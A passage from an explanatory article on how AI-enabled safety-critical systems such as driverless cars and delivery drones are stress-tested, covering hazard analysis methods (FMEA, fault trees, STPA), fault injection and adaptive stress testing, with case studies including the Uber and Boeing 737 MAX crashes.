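# How Rigorously AI Systems Must Be Tested for Failure in Life-Critical and Security-Critical Uses

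## What does it mean to test an AI system beyond normal conditions?

Testing an AI system beyond normal conditions means running it in circumstances harder or stranger than those its makers built it for, to find out where it fails and how badly. This matters most where a failure can kill people or leave a country open to attack, as it can in driverless cars, hospitals and weapons. Engineers have long tested ordinary machines this way. AI systems need such testing more because most of them now rely on machine learning, in which a program adjusts many internal numbers until it fits a large collection of examples. Nobody writes down the rule that results.

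### The basic terms

Suppose a car brakes when a program finds a person in its path, using pictures from the car's camera. The makers trained the program mainly on pictures taken on clear days through a clean lens. Clear weather and a clean lens are the system's *nominal conditions*, the ordinary conditions its makers designed and trained it for, with all its parts working.

The *operational design domain* is the stated set of conditions in which the makers intend people to use the system. Guidance from the University of York mentions restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, so the camera's domain might read "city streets, daylight, no fog". A car may still meet fog on the road, so BSI's *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), a vocabulary from the British Standards Institution, has a second term, the target operational domain, for the conditions a vehicle may actually meet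 where its operator deploys it. Some of these conditions may lie outside the design domain.

An *edge case* is a rare situation, or a rare combination of ordinary ones, at or beyond the limits of what the makers built the system to handle. One example is a pedestrian in a chicken costume. Another is a child crouching on a wet road with the low sun behind her, a rare combination of common conditions. (BSI uses "edge case" only for a single rare value and calls the rare combination a "corner case", but the looser usage covers both.) Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, stress that these situations are unexpected as well as rare, which is why a developer cannot list them all. Edge cases also differ between systems because they depend on the design, including the choice of sensors, as participants at a European workshop pointed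 out (Connected Automated Driving, 2021). For example, a heat-sensing camera may work well on a street that is too dark for an ordinary one.

*Degraded conditions* are those in which something is missing or worse than it should be, such as mud on the lens, a failed camera, corrupted image data, or fog. They need not be rare edge cases. Fog is a degraded condition even on a coast road that gets it every week.

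A *failure mode* is a particular way in which a system or one of its parts can fail. The program can miss a person, detect one who is not there, or detect a real one half a second too late. The camera can freeze and keep sending the same picture. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to injury, death or loss of security, in this case a car moving towards a person without braking. Not every failure creates a hazard. Missing someone behind a garden fence creates none. Braking for a person who is not there does little harm in a car park but a great deal on a motorway with a lorry close behind. Hazard analysis, which comes before testing, traces which failures lead to which hazards.

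A *stress test* deliberately takes the system outside normal conditions to find where and how it fails. In the usual test of a learned system, developers set aside some of the pictures before training and check the program on those, so the test pictures resemble the training pictures, including the clear weather. In a stress test, developers fill a hall with artificial fog and push a dummy across the car's path, smear the lens, or cut the camera signal halfway through, which engineers call fault injection. *Measuring Robustness*, a training card for UK defence projects, calls for similar tests with degraded inputs, noise and ambiguous scenes.

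### Reliable, robust, secure

A system can be reliable, robust or secure without being the other two, though people often use the words interchangeably. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards institute is now revising, takes its definitions from international standards. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in a variety of circumstances. Security concerns protection against people who want to break into, corrupt or misuse the system.

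Suppose one camera system works every clear day for three years but detects almost nothing in fog, which makes it reliable but not robust. A second works equally well in fog, rain and dusk, but its computer crashes about once a week for no visible reason, so it is robust but not reliable. A third is both reliable and robust, but anyone with a laptop can get into it through an open wireless connection and switch off the braking. It is not secure, and no amount of driving in bad weather would have revealed the fault.

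Definitions of reliability and robustness vary. A companion UK defence card, *What does Reliability mean in the context of AI development*, counts predictable performance in extreme or adverse environments as part of reliability, and puts resistance to hostile interference partly under robustness. So a claim that a system is "99.9% reliable" means little unless the developer states the conditions and whether anyone was trying to make the system fail.

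### Built correctly, or the right thing to build

Engineers verify a finished system by checking whether it meets its specification, and validate it by checking whether it suits its intended use. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, describes verification as checking whether the makers built the system correctly, and validation as checking whether they built the right system.

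A fatal crash shows how much answers to this question can differ. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car's radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact, Fortune (2019) reported from the investigation. She was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the investigators found that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

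A car could match that design perfectly and still be unfit for a street, because people cross streets wherever they choose. Testing in fog or with a broken sensor might not have exposed the problem. Someone had to check whether the design's assumptions about pedestrians were true.

### Why learned systems need more of this

Suppose a programmer writes a rule that the car brakes for any object nearer than 30 metres. A tester can read the rule, try 29 and 31 metres, and reasonably expect 12 metres to work as well. Hand-written programs still fail in ways nobody foresaw, and large ones do so regularly, but testers can read the code to see where the boundaries lie.

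Nobody can write the corresponding rule for what a person looks like in a picture. The National Academies observe that each learned component has a set of training examples instead of a written specification. Those examples are always an incomplete specification, since nobody can collect one for every possible input. The program may also learn a different rule from the one its makers intended. Researchers found that a program for telling bears from dogs was relying on snow in the background. It would still have scored well on test pictures with the same snowy bears.

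Anyone who deploys a program trained on examples assumes that an input lying between two training examples will get a response lying between theirs. This is hard to guarantee for some learning methods. Mathematical proof can replace the assumption in a few narrow cases, for instance by showing that no change to a picture below a certain total size will alter the program's answer. But the National Academies judged in 2025 that proof methods do not scale to large neural networks, which handle vision in most such systems, and that verification therefore has to rely on testing.

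AI systems can also fail on rare events. Training usually lowers the average error over all examples, even if this reduces accuracy on uncommon cases, as long as accuracy on common ones improves more. The errors on uncommon cases go unnoticed while the mix of cases stays the same, but they become apparent when the mix changes, which specialists call distribution shift. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used in a hospital with very different patients.

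The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, says it is certain that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways.

### How an average hides a failure

The camera system's makers test it on 10,000 pictures, each showing one person, and 100 of the pictures were taken in fog. The system misses 0.6% of the people in clear air and 40% of those in fog.

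| Condition | Pictures | Error rate | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 9,900 | 0.6% | about 59 |
| Fog | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| All | 10,000 | about 1% | about 99 |

The makers can truthfully advertise 99% accuracy, but in a week of fog the same program misses four people in ten. If *f* is the share of foggy pictures, the overall error is 0.6% × (1 − *f*) + 40% × *f*. In the test, *f* was one in a hundred, which gives an error of about 1%. At one in ten, the error is about 4.5%. In the foggy week *f* is 1, so the error is 40% and the clear-air error rate no longer affects it.

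The average error can even improve while the danger grows. If the makers retrain the program and its error falls to 0.2% in clear air but rises to 55% in fog, it will miss about 20 people in the clear pictures and 55 in the foggy ones, 75 in all. The overall error still drops from 1% to 0.75%, so a team that watches only that figure will release the new version.

The obvious remedy is to split the results by condition, which NIST suggests only as something that accuracy measurements "may include". Doing so reveals that some conditions have too few examples. If the system misses 40 of 100 foggy pictures, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 50%. If only three of those pictures show a child in fog at dusk, the test gives almost no information about that case. Developers have to collect rare conditions deliberately, and there are methods for finding the ones that matter.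 The National Academies want developers to set a separate accuracy target for each scenario, stricter where the harm would be worse. They conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistics give too little weight to rare events.

Another remedy would be for the system to recognise the fog and stop, or hand control back to the driver, but the part that recognises fog may itself be a learned program working from the same degraded image. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, is investigating a case of this kind. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and includes software meant to detect when their view has degraded. The regulator identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either did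 not detect glare or airborne matter that was impairing its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the collision. Tesla concluded that a later update to the detection software might have made a difference in three of the nine.

Nine crashes in an estimated 2.4 million vehicles are not enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody has published how far those vehicles drove in poor visibility. NHTSA also thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. In March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, so it had not yet determined whether there was a defect.

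A system can also perform poorly in common conditions. For its *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), the American Automobile Association (AAA) repeated a 2019 night-time test of cars that brake automatically for pedestrians. The 2019 cars had avoided none of the collisions, while the 2025 cars avoided 60%. AAA also tested the newer cars with the pedestrian dummy in high-visibility clothing. They avoided it 95% of the time by day, but at night the clothing helped in some runs and made the car fail to detect the dummy at all in others. More than three-quarters of pedestrian deaths happen after dark, so a good daytime score covers the smaller part of the problem.

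### When a use is critical

A use is life-critical if a failure can kill or seriously injure someone. It is security-critical if a failure can give an enemy or a criminal an opportunity to exploit, or make a state lose control over something it must protect. *Measuring Reliability*, another of the UK defence cards, lists loss of life, strategic disadvantage and breaches of international law as the consequences to weigh, and a single military failure could cause all three.

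How critical an AI system is depends on its use. The same software for detecting people can count shoppers in a mall, where missing someone makes the count wrong, or trigger a car's brakes. It can also inform a targeting decision, where the Air Force study warns of significant consequences from one wrong label. Much also depends on whether something can catch an error before it causes harm, such as a second sensor or a person with enough time to check.

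For risks of death or serious injury, NIST asks for the "most thorough risk management process" but leaves open how thorough that is. Testing could always go on longer, and it never reaches every condition. Delay also does harm. Brakes that stop six in ten night-time collisions on a test track are far from safe, but a regulator that required them to stop all ten would have kept them off the road. Safety standards deal with this by setting levels of rigour that demand more work as the possible harm grows, but they were developed for machines that follow rules written by people. For learned systems, the question is how much testing makers and operators owe other people, including those who, like Herzberg, never chose to take part, before exposing them to the risk.

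## How are the worst failures identified before testing starts?

Nobody can test a system in every condition, so analysts first work out which failures could do the most harm and what would cause them. They do much of this on paper, ideally before the system is built, and testers use the results to decide where to look.

For example, a delivery drone that lands in gardens must not strike people. A learned program, the detector, checks pictures from a downward-facing camera for people. The flight computer lands the drone if the detector reports nobody and makes the drone climb away if the detector reports someone. A second program, the safety monitor, checks the detector's output and triggers a climb if the detector seems to have failed. A remote operator watches the camera picture and can also trigger a climb by radio.

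### Starting from the worst outcome

The bluntest way to begin is to ask "what is the worst thing that could happen?" The question comes from *If the AI-enabled system did not work as intended*, a card for UK military project teams, made with the defence laboratory Dstl. The card lists six kinds of scenario to consider:

- An attacker deceives the system with misleading inputs.
- The system handles a moral choice badly, such as whose life to put first in a crash.
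- Biased, corrupted or incomplete data distort its decisions.
- It fails under the stress of real operations, for instance when a network connection drops.
- It misreads what people intend, or misidentifies a target.
- A self-learning system pursues the wrong goal, such as efficiency at the expense of safety.

The card also warns against judging the scale of harm by how dangerous a machine looks. A commander who trusts a false recommendation when making a strategic decision could do far more damage than an autonomous weapon could in any single action.

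This is a prompt for discussion, and its disclaimer says it does not replace the ministry's own ethical risk assessment. The question is also about a system that did not work as intended, so it can miss a flaw in the design itself, such as the one in the Herzberg crash, where the design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

### From a broken part to its consequences

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through a system part by part. They list the ways each part can fail and trace what would happen next. A few rows for the drone might look like this:

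| Part | Failure mode | Effect on the drone | Can it injure someone by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotor | Stops | Falls | Yes |
| Camera | Goes dark | Climbs away | No |
| Camera | Freezes on an old picture | Lands on a lawn that may no longer be empty | No, if the monitor notices |
| Detector | Misses a person | Starts to land on them | No, if the monitor notices |
| Radio | Loses contact | Ignores the operator's orders | No |

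Separating the failure modes can greatly change the estimated risk. The NASA manual *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of two amplifiers working side by side, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If any failure brought down the whole system, the risk would be the sum, 2 in 1,000. But in nine failures out of ten, the failed amplifier goes silent and the other keeps working. Only the remaining tenth count as critical, so the risk from single failures is 2 in 10,000.

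The detector's row is harder to fill in than the rotor's, because a learned program can give a wrong answer even when nothing in it is broken. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, suggest asking how often the program's answers are acceptable, whether the bad ones follow a pattern, and whether the same input always gets the same answer. They also suggest asking whether a small change in the input changes the answer greatly, how the program handles uncertainty, and whether performance falls off gradually near the edge of the design domain. Questions like these split "misses a person" into testable failure modes. For example, the detector might miss people who are lying down, lose the same person from one picture to the next, or report high confidence in thick fog.

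Larwood and colleagues also ask whether people will use the output as the designer intended. In their invented example, an AI assistant recommends a landing order that an air traffic controller cannot follow, perhaps because it keeps changing. The controller may learn to ignore it, or may accept it without understanding it. Larwood and colleagues want analysts to find such problems during design, because finding them later takes more time and money.

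FMEA is good at finding obscure parts whose failure would be serious, because analysts examine every part. But they consider only one fault at a time, so the table lists a lost radio link as harmless, which is true only while everything else works. Stamatelatos and colleagues add that FMEA is useless if analysts merely fill in forms.

### From the accident back to its causes

Fault tree analysis runs the other way. Analysts name one accident and ask what could immediately cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, until they reach single parts or human mistakes. They join causes with OR where any one is enough and with AND where all must happen together. The top of the drone's tree might read:

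- A person is struck because a rotor stops and the drone falls, OR
- because the drone lands on someone, which requires that
  - the flight computer receives no report of a person, AND
  - the monitor does not order a climb, AND
  - the operator does not order a climb.

One frozen camera can cause all three of the failures that the second branch requires. The computer may receive no report because the camera has frozen, and the monitor and the operator may both stay silent because they work from the same frozen picture. The analyst who wrote "if the monitor notices" in the FMEA table was therefore wrong.

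A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is just enough to cause the accident. A stopped rotor is a cut set by itself, and so is the frozen camera. Another has three failures: the detector misses a person, the monitor misses the error, and the radio link is down. To estimate the risk, analysts multiply the probabilities within each set and add the results. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that often only 10% to 20% of the basic events contribute much to the total, so the calculation also shows where more testing would be worth the money.

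According to the same manual, a calculation early in the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back. The result discouraged NASA, which gave up such calculations and relied on FMEA and other non-numerical methods until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

A fault tree covers only the accident at its top. Analysts of the Minuteman nuclear missile drew three trees, one each for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch. The drone's tree for striking people has no branch for a parcel dropped on a motorway, but an analyst going through the drone's parts could find this failure on reaching the parcel hook. The NASA manual therefore recommends working in both directions, from accidents back to their causes and from parts forward to the effects of their failure.

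### When safeguards share a cause

Multiplying probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of three identical components, such as pumps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a billion. But suppose one failure in a hundred comes from something that affects all three, such as a manufacturing flaw. The chance of losing all three is then 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 100, or 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as high.

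The shared cause could be fog for the drone. Suppose 1% of its landings are in fog, where the detector fails 10% of the time and the monitor misses half of those failures. The detector almost never fails in clear air, but the developers can still test the monitor there by feeding it false detections, and it misses 0.5% of them.

| | Clear air (99% of landings) | Fog (1% of landings) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
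| Detector fails | almost 0 | 10% | about 0.1% |
| Monitor misses a failure | 0.5% | 50% | about 1% |
| Both happen | almost 0 | 5% | about 0.05% |

A manager who knows only the first two averages will multiply 1 in 1,000 by 1 in 100 and expect both programs to fail together on 1 landing in 100,000. The true rate is 1% × 10% × 50%, or 5 in 10,000, which is fifty times higher. Nearly all the detector's failures happen in fog, so the monitor's good record in clear air hardly matters. The factor of fifty is the monitor's miss rate in fog, 50%, divided by its average miss rate, 1%.

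A monitor that used radar might do better, provided it did not share some other weakness with the camera. Either way, the developers need to run the detector and the monitor together in fog and count how often both fail at once, because even accurate separate tests do not measure this.

Sometimes a failure disables the safeguard meant to deal with it. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft whose ventilation system was supposed to clear smoke from a failing battery. When a battery failed, the unit that powered the ventilation also shut down, and the valves could not open. The battery's manufacturer had expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

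### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson and Thomas's handbook describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that also covers accidents in which every part works. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Its computer was supposed to shut off the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs registered touchdown, but unfolding the legs also set off the sensors. The software treated these signals as a landing and stopped the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers knew the legs would produce such signals, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements.

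STPA has four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the drone, the loss is an injury and the hazard is its rotors turning within three metres of a person. Next they draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back. The operator and the monitor send commands to the flight computer, which controls the rotors, and the camera and detector supply the information.

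In the third step, they take each order and ask how it could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways, shown here for the order to climb:

| How the order is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A person walks under the drone and it keeps descending |
| Something gives it at the wrong moment | The drone takes off while a customer is bending over it |
| It comes too early or too late | The drone starts to climb after it has reached head height |
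| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The drone climbs one metre and hovers just above the person |

The fourth step is to explain how each of these could happen. Suppose the detector removes a person from its list two seconds after it last detects them. A child steps under a garden parasol, two seconds pass, and the flight computer lands the drone because the list is empty. The camera, the detector and the computer have all done what their makers specified, so the FMEA table has no row for this accident. The analysis yields a test with a dummy and a parasol, and a new design rule that anyone who disappears counts as present until the camera shows them leaving.

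Analysts also look for cases where the command is correct but the drone does not carry it out, perhaps because a cold battery cannot supply enough power.

According to Leveson and Thomas, in all the comparisons so far, STPA found every accident cause that older methods found, found many more, and cost less. However, they are promoting their own method, and for details they refer readers to presentations at workshops devoted to it. Fault trees can include software faults and human errors, and the NASA manual explains how to model human errors. Leveson's deeper objection is that probabilities make sense for parts that fail at random, but software and people don't fail that way. The parasol flaw, for example, will produce the same error every time a child hides for two seconds.

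STPA doesn't estimate how likely an accident is, because analysts deliberately assume the worst circumstances. They can rank the drone's scenarios by potential harm, but a team with time for only ten tests would also want to know how likely each scenario is, such as how often children hide under parasols.

### Limits instead of faults

The car industry has one standard for electronics that malfunction, ISO 26262, and another for harm that comes from a system's limits. The second, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), covers "functional insufficiencies", which means that the specification leaves something out or that a part that is working normally does not perform well enough.

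ISO 26262 covers a laser sensor that has lost sensitivity, while ISO 21448 covers a working sensor whose beam scatters in fog. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that some cases fall under both, such as a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside. ISO 21448 matters even for parts that ISO 26262 places few demands on. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that a perception program in the lowest class of ISO 26262 can still cause a hazard by missing an object, without any fault in the hardware or software.

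In ISO 21448, a triggering condition is the circumstance that brings out such a weakness. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) uses the example of a car passing parked vehicles. The car cannot correctly predict what a pedestrian hidden behind them will do, because its specification does not mention hidden areas. The triggering condition is a pedestrian standing in one. From this, engineers can derive requirements for the car's behaviour and for its training data, which must include labelled hidden areas.

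Engineers then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, they improve the part or restrict what the system may do, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains in its summary of the standard. They must also keep monitoring the system once it is in use. According to BSI's *Driving safety forward*, engineers test to verify that the system copes with the triggering conditions they know about, and to validate it across enough of its real environment to discover others.

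### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, killing 157. On both flights an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down when it should not have.

Boeing added MCAS because the plane's new, larger engines tended to raise the nose when the wings met the air at a steep angle. If a sensor measured too steep an angle during manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS adjusted the tail to bring the nose down. The plane had two such sensors, and a high reading from either one was enough to trigger MCAS, so a false reading from one sensor was a cut set of one in fault-tree terms. On the Lion Air flight the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and on the Ethiopian flight about 59 degrees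 higher.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how Boeing's analysts assessed the possibility that MCAS might act without cause. They rated the hazard "major", two classes below "catastrophic", and this rating helped determine how strict the design requirements were. The rating depended on pilots quickly recognising and correcting the problem, which guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, allowed manufacturers to assume.

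Boeing had pilots respond in a simulator while engineers moved the tail as MCAS would. The engineers did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause this movement, so the test left out the reading's other effects. In the real cockpits, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts reported that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing's test started at the nose-down command, but an analyst who starts from "sensor reads high" and works forward, as in FMEA, also finds the alarms.

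The real crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The Lion Air pilots faced more than 20 nose-down commands in about six minutes and did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the motor that moves the tail, as the procedure required, but by then the plane was so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling back on the controls to hold it level. On the Lion Air plane's previous flight, a different crew had the same fault and landed safely after switching off the motor.

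The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. It based its account of the crashes on preliminary reports, but it based its criticism of Boeing's assessment on its own review of the company's documents. It was also concerned that manufacturers were still using the same process for other aircraft.

MCAS followed a fixed rule and used no machine learning. Engineers could read that rule and still misjudged what would happen when it took effect, and predicting this is no easier when the rule is hidden in a neural network. In many AI systems, as with MCAS, one bad input can set off a dangerous action and a person is the last safeguard. In fog, the drone's operator might face a visibility warning, a disagreement between detector and monitor, and a list of people that changes every second. If the hazard analysis relies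 on the operator to order a climb within two seconds, someone has to test whether operators can do so with all three on the screen.

### What nobody thought of

All these methods depend on what the people using them can imagine. A fault tree contains only the faults that its analyst considers realistic, as Stamatelatos and colleagues acknowledge. Much also depends on where analysts draw the system's boundary. In *Fault Tree Handbook*, the US nuclear regulator's earlier manual, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) call this perhaps the most vital decision in defining the system. If analysts include only the drone, they will not find the neighbour's equipment that jams its radio. Leveson and Thomas say that their four kinds of unsafe order are provably complete, but analysts still have to think of specific cases, such as the customer bending over the landed drone.

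The worst failures are harder to identify in advance for learned systems, because many of these systems work in what the National Academies call open worlds, where new kinds of object turn up even inside the operational design domain. Developers can add an alarm for unfamiliar objects, but they can test it only on examples they already have. They must assume that the unfamiliar objects the system meets later will resemble those examples, and nobody can check this before deployment.

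ISO 21448 allows for some dangerous situations remaining unknown. It calls for evidence that a vehicle is sufficiently unlikely to meet one, according to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* from ASAM, an automotive standards association. To find more of these situations before the public encounters them, developers also use automated search, including AI agents that generate difficult scenes in a simulator, as in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026).

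## How do testers find the conditions in which a system fails?

A hazard analysis gives testers a list of conditions to try. For the delivery drone, the list includes fog, a frozen camera and a child hidden under a parasol. Testers then have to run the system, usually in a simulator first, to find out what the analysis cannot show, such as how thick the fog must be before the detector starts missing people, or how many landings in a million would injure someone.

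*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three goals of testing: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Simpler tests check only one condition or one part of the system.

| Question about the drone | Method |
|---|---|
| How thick can fog get before the detector misses people? | Graded degradation |
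| What happens if the camera freezes two metres above the lawn? | Fault injection |
| What is the likeliest way for a landing to injure someone? | Adaptive stress testing |
| How many landings in a million would injure someone? | Random testing, importance sampling or subset simulation |

### Making conditions worse in steps

In a degradation test, testers take pictures that the detector handles well and spoil them by measured amounts. They might add noise, blur or shadow, black out part of each picture, or drop 1%, then 5%, then 20% of the pictures. The scene stays the same, so any loss of performance must come from the damage. They then plot the error rate against the severity. Suppose two detectors give these results in artificial fog:

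| Visibility | Detector A misses | Detector B misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.5% | 1% |
| 200 m | 1% | 3% |
| 100 m | 2% | 6% |
| 50 m | 45% | 11% |
| 25 m | 90% | 20% |

Detector A is better in clear air and light fog, but its performance collapses somewhere between 100 and 50 metres of visibility, so testers would add more steps in that range to find out where. The maker could still use A if the drone measured visibility reliably and did not land when it was below, say, 120 metres. B gets worse gradually, which gives a monitor more time to react as the fog thickens. The averages over the five rows are 28% for A and 8% for B, but they don't show A's collapse, and they depend on which five levels the testers chose.

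Plotting the detector's confidence also helps. If A still reports 95% confidence at 50 metres, where it misses nearly half the people, the monitor cannot use that figure to recognise fog.

Degradations can do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. Fog alone and blur alone might each lower accuracy by two percentage points, and both together by thirty. Five kinds of degradation at five levels each require only 25 tests if testers apply them one at a time, but there are 7,776 combinations if each kind can also be absent. Computer-generated fog may also lack features of real fog, such as droplets on the lens, so testers need to check a few fog levels with a real camera in a fog chamber.

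### Breaking a part on purpose

Recorded pictures are enough to test a detector, but to see what the rest of the drone does after a part fails, testers inject a fault into the running system. They record a normal landing, repeat it with one fault at a chosen place and moment, and compare the two. They note whether the monitor detected the fault, how long it took and what the drone did next. A small program between the camera and the detector can freeze, delay or corrupt the pictures. Testers can also pull out a cable or change a number in the computer's memory.

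Whether a system fails can depend on when the fault occurs. Suppose the drone descends at two metres a second, and the monitor triggers a climb after two seconds of identical pictures. If the camera freezes at 20 metres, the drone is ten seconds from the ground and the monitor reacts in time. If it freezes at two metres, the drone lands before the monitor reacts. A team that injected the fault only at 20 metres would record a pass.

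Testers should also try faults that are hard to notice. A dead height sensor sends nothing, which is easy to detect, but one whose reading drifts by ten centimetres a second keeps sending plausible numbers.

Where testers introduce a fault matters just as much. Boeing's simulator test of MCAS did not set off the cockpit alarms because its engineers introduced the fault at the tail instead of at the sensor.

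Fault injection covers failures that other tests leave out. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran eight self-driving programs through difficult traffic but assumed that the tyres, brakes and steering all worked. They point out that testing for failures in these parts requires separate techniques, including fault injection.

If a system has ten parts, each with four possible faults that can occur at any of the 60 seconds of a landing, there are 2,400 single-fault tests, and a simulator can run them all. Pairs of faults in different parts make about 2.6 million tests. With wind and moving people as well, there are too many combinations to try, so testers use a program to search for the dangerous ones.

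### Searching for the likeliest accident

In adaptive stress testing, a search program controls everything in the simulation that the drone does not. At each second of a simulated landing, the program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, a lost camera image or the customer taking a step. It runs the landing thousands of times and learns which choices lead to an accident.

It is easy to cause an accident in a simulator. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment, which no driver could avoid. They therefore look for the most probable series of disturbances that ends in failure. If *x*₁ is the disturbance in the first second, *x*₂ in the second, and so on to *x*ₙ, the search program tries to make this product as large as possible:

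*p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ), provided that the run ends in a failure.

Each probability comes from a model of the environment and can depend on the situation at that moment. The program pursues this goal through a score. Each step subtracts the negative logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so rarer events lower the score more. The score uses logarithms because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the run ends in a failure, the score gets a large bonus. If not, it drops by the distance by which the drone missed the person, which shows whether the program is getting closer.

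Suppose that in any one second nothing happens with probability 0.8, a light gust comes with 0.1, the camera loses a picture with 0.05, the customer steps forward with 0.02, and a violent gust comes with 0.00001. (Harmless events make up the rest.) Two series of disturbances both end with the drone striking the customer:

| | Path A | Cost | Path B | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second 1 | Nothing | 0.22 | Light gust | 2.30 |
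| Second 2 | Nothing | 0.22 | Lost picture | 3.00 |
| Second 3 | Violent gust | 11.51 | Customer steps forward | 3.91 |
| Whole path | 6.4 in a million | 11.96 | 100 in a million | 9.21 |

Path B is about 16 times as likely as path A, even though B requires three everyday events and A requires only one violent gust, so the program returns B. An engineer who had considered only violent gusts would learn that the three everyday events together are more likely to cause a failure.

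The bonus has to be large enough to rank path B above a harmless landing. Such a landing loses 0.67 points, plus another 5 if the drone misses the customer by five metres, and without a bonus it would still rank above path B.

The program does not need access to the system's inner workings. Lee and colleagues had it choose the starting numbers for the simulator's random-number generator, which determine all the random events that follow. Anyone who enters the same numbers can reproduce the accident and study it.

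The most likely path may not belong to the most likely kind of accident. Suppose an accident can happen in a thousand slightly different ways, each with a chance of one in a million. That accident is ten times as likely as path B, but the search ranks each of the thousand ways below path B.

### What the search found in ACAS X

ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to replace an older system, TCAS. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes during development. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

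For encounters between two aircraft, the testers drew the starting positions from a statistical model of US radar data and chose situations likely to end badly. The search program controlled how the pilots flew, except that each pilot obeyed the first instruction to climb or descend after five seconds and any later instruction after three seconds. The simulated sensors made no errors.

The program found a near-collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, plain random simulation found no near-collisions in the same computing time.

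Most of the near-collisions had several causes. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot reacted, so the pilot instructed to climb started from below the other plane. The most useful case involved three aircraft. ACAS X decides which plane climbs and which descends by exchanging messages between pairs of planes. In rare circumstances, all three planes received conflicting messages and were instructed to keep the same climb rate, so they approached one another without separating in altitude. The developers already knew of the problem, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it.

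Lee and colleagues also ran both systems side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. Using 2,700 starting situations to search for each system's failures, they found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 that happened only with TCAS. Some of the 28 arose because ACAS X waits longer before it alerts the pilots, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when planes are climbing or descending fast. This weakness would not show up in an average, because ACAS X is safer overall. In about six million random simulated encounters, its near-collision rate was 1.7 in 10,000, compared with 2.2 for TCAS.

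In 82 of the two-aircraft searches, the program found no near-collision. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible from those starting positions or the program had missed one.

Others have since adapted the method. Agogino's *AI Verification Tools* presents AdaStress, a NASA tool that applies it to systems such as large neural networks. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) use it to test a ship's collision-avoidance system. Their search program steers several other ships at once and loses points for abrupt changes of course, which keeps the encounters realistic.

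### Why a found failure is not a failure rate

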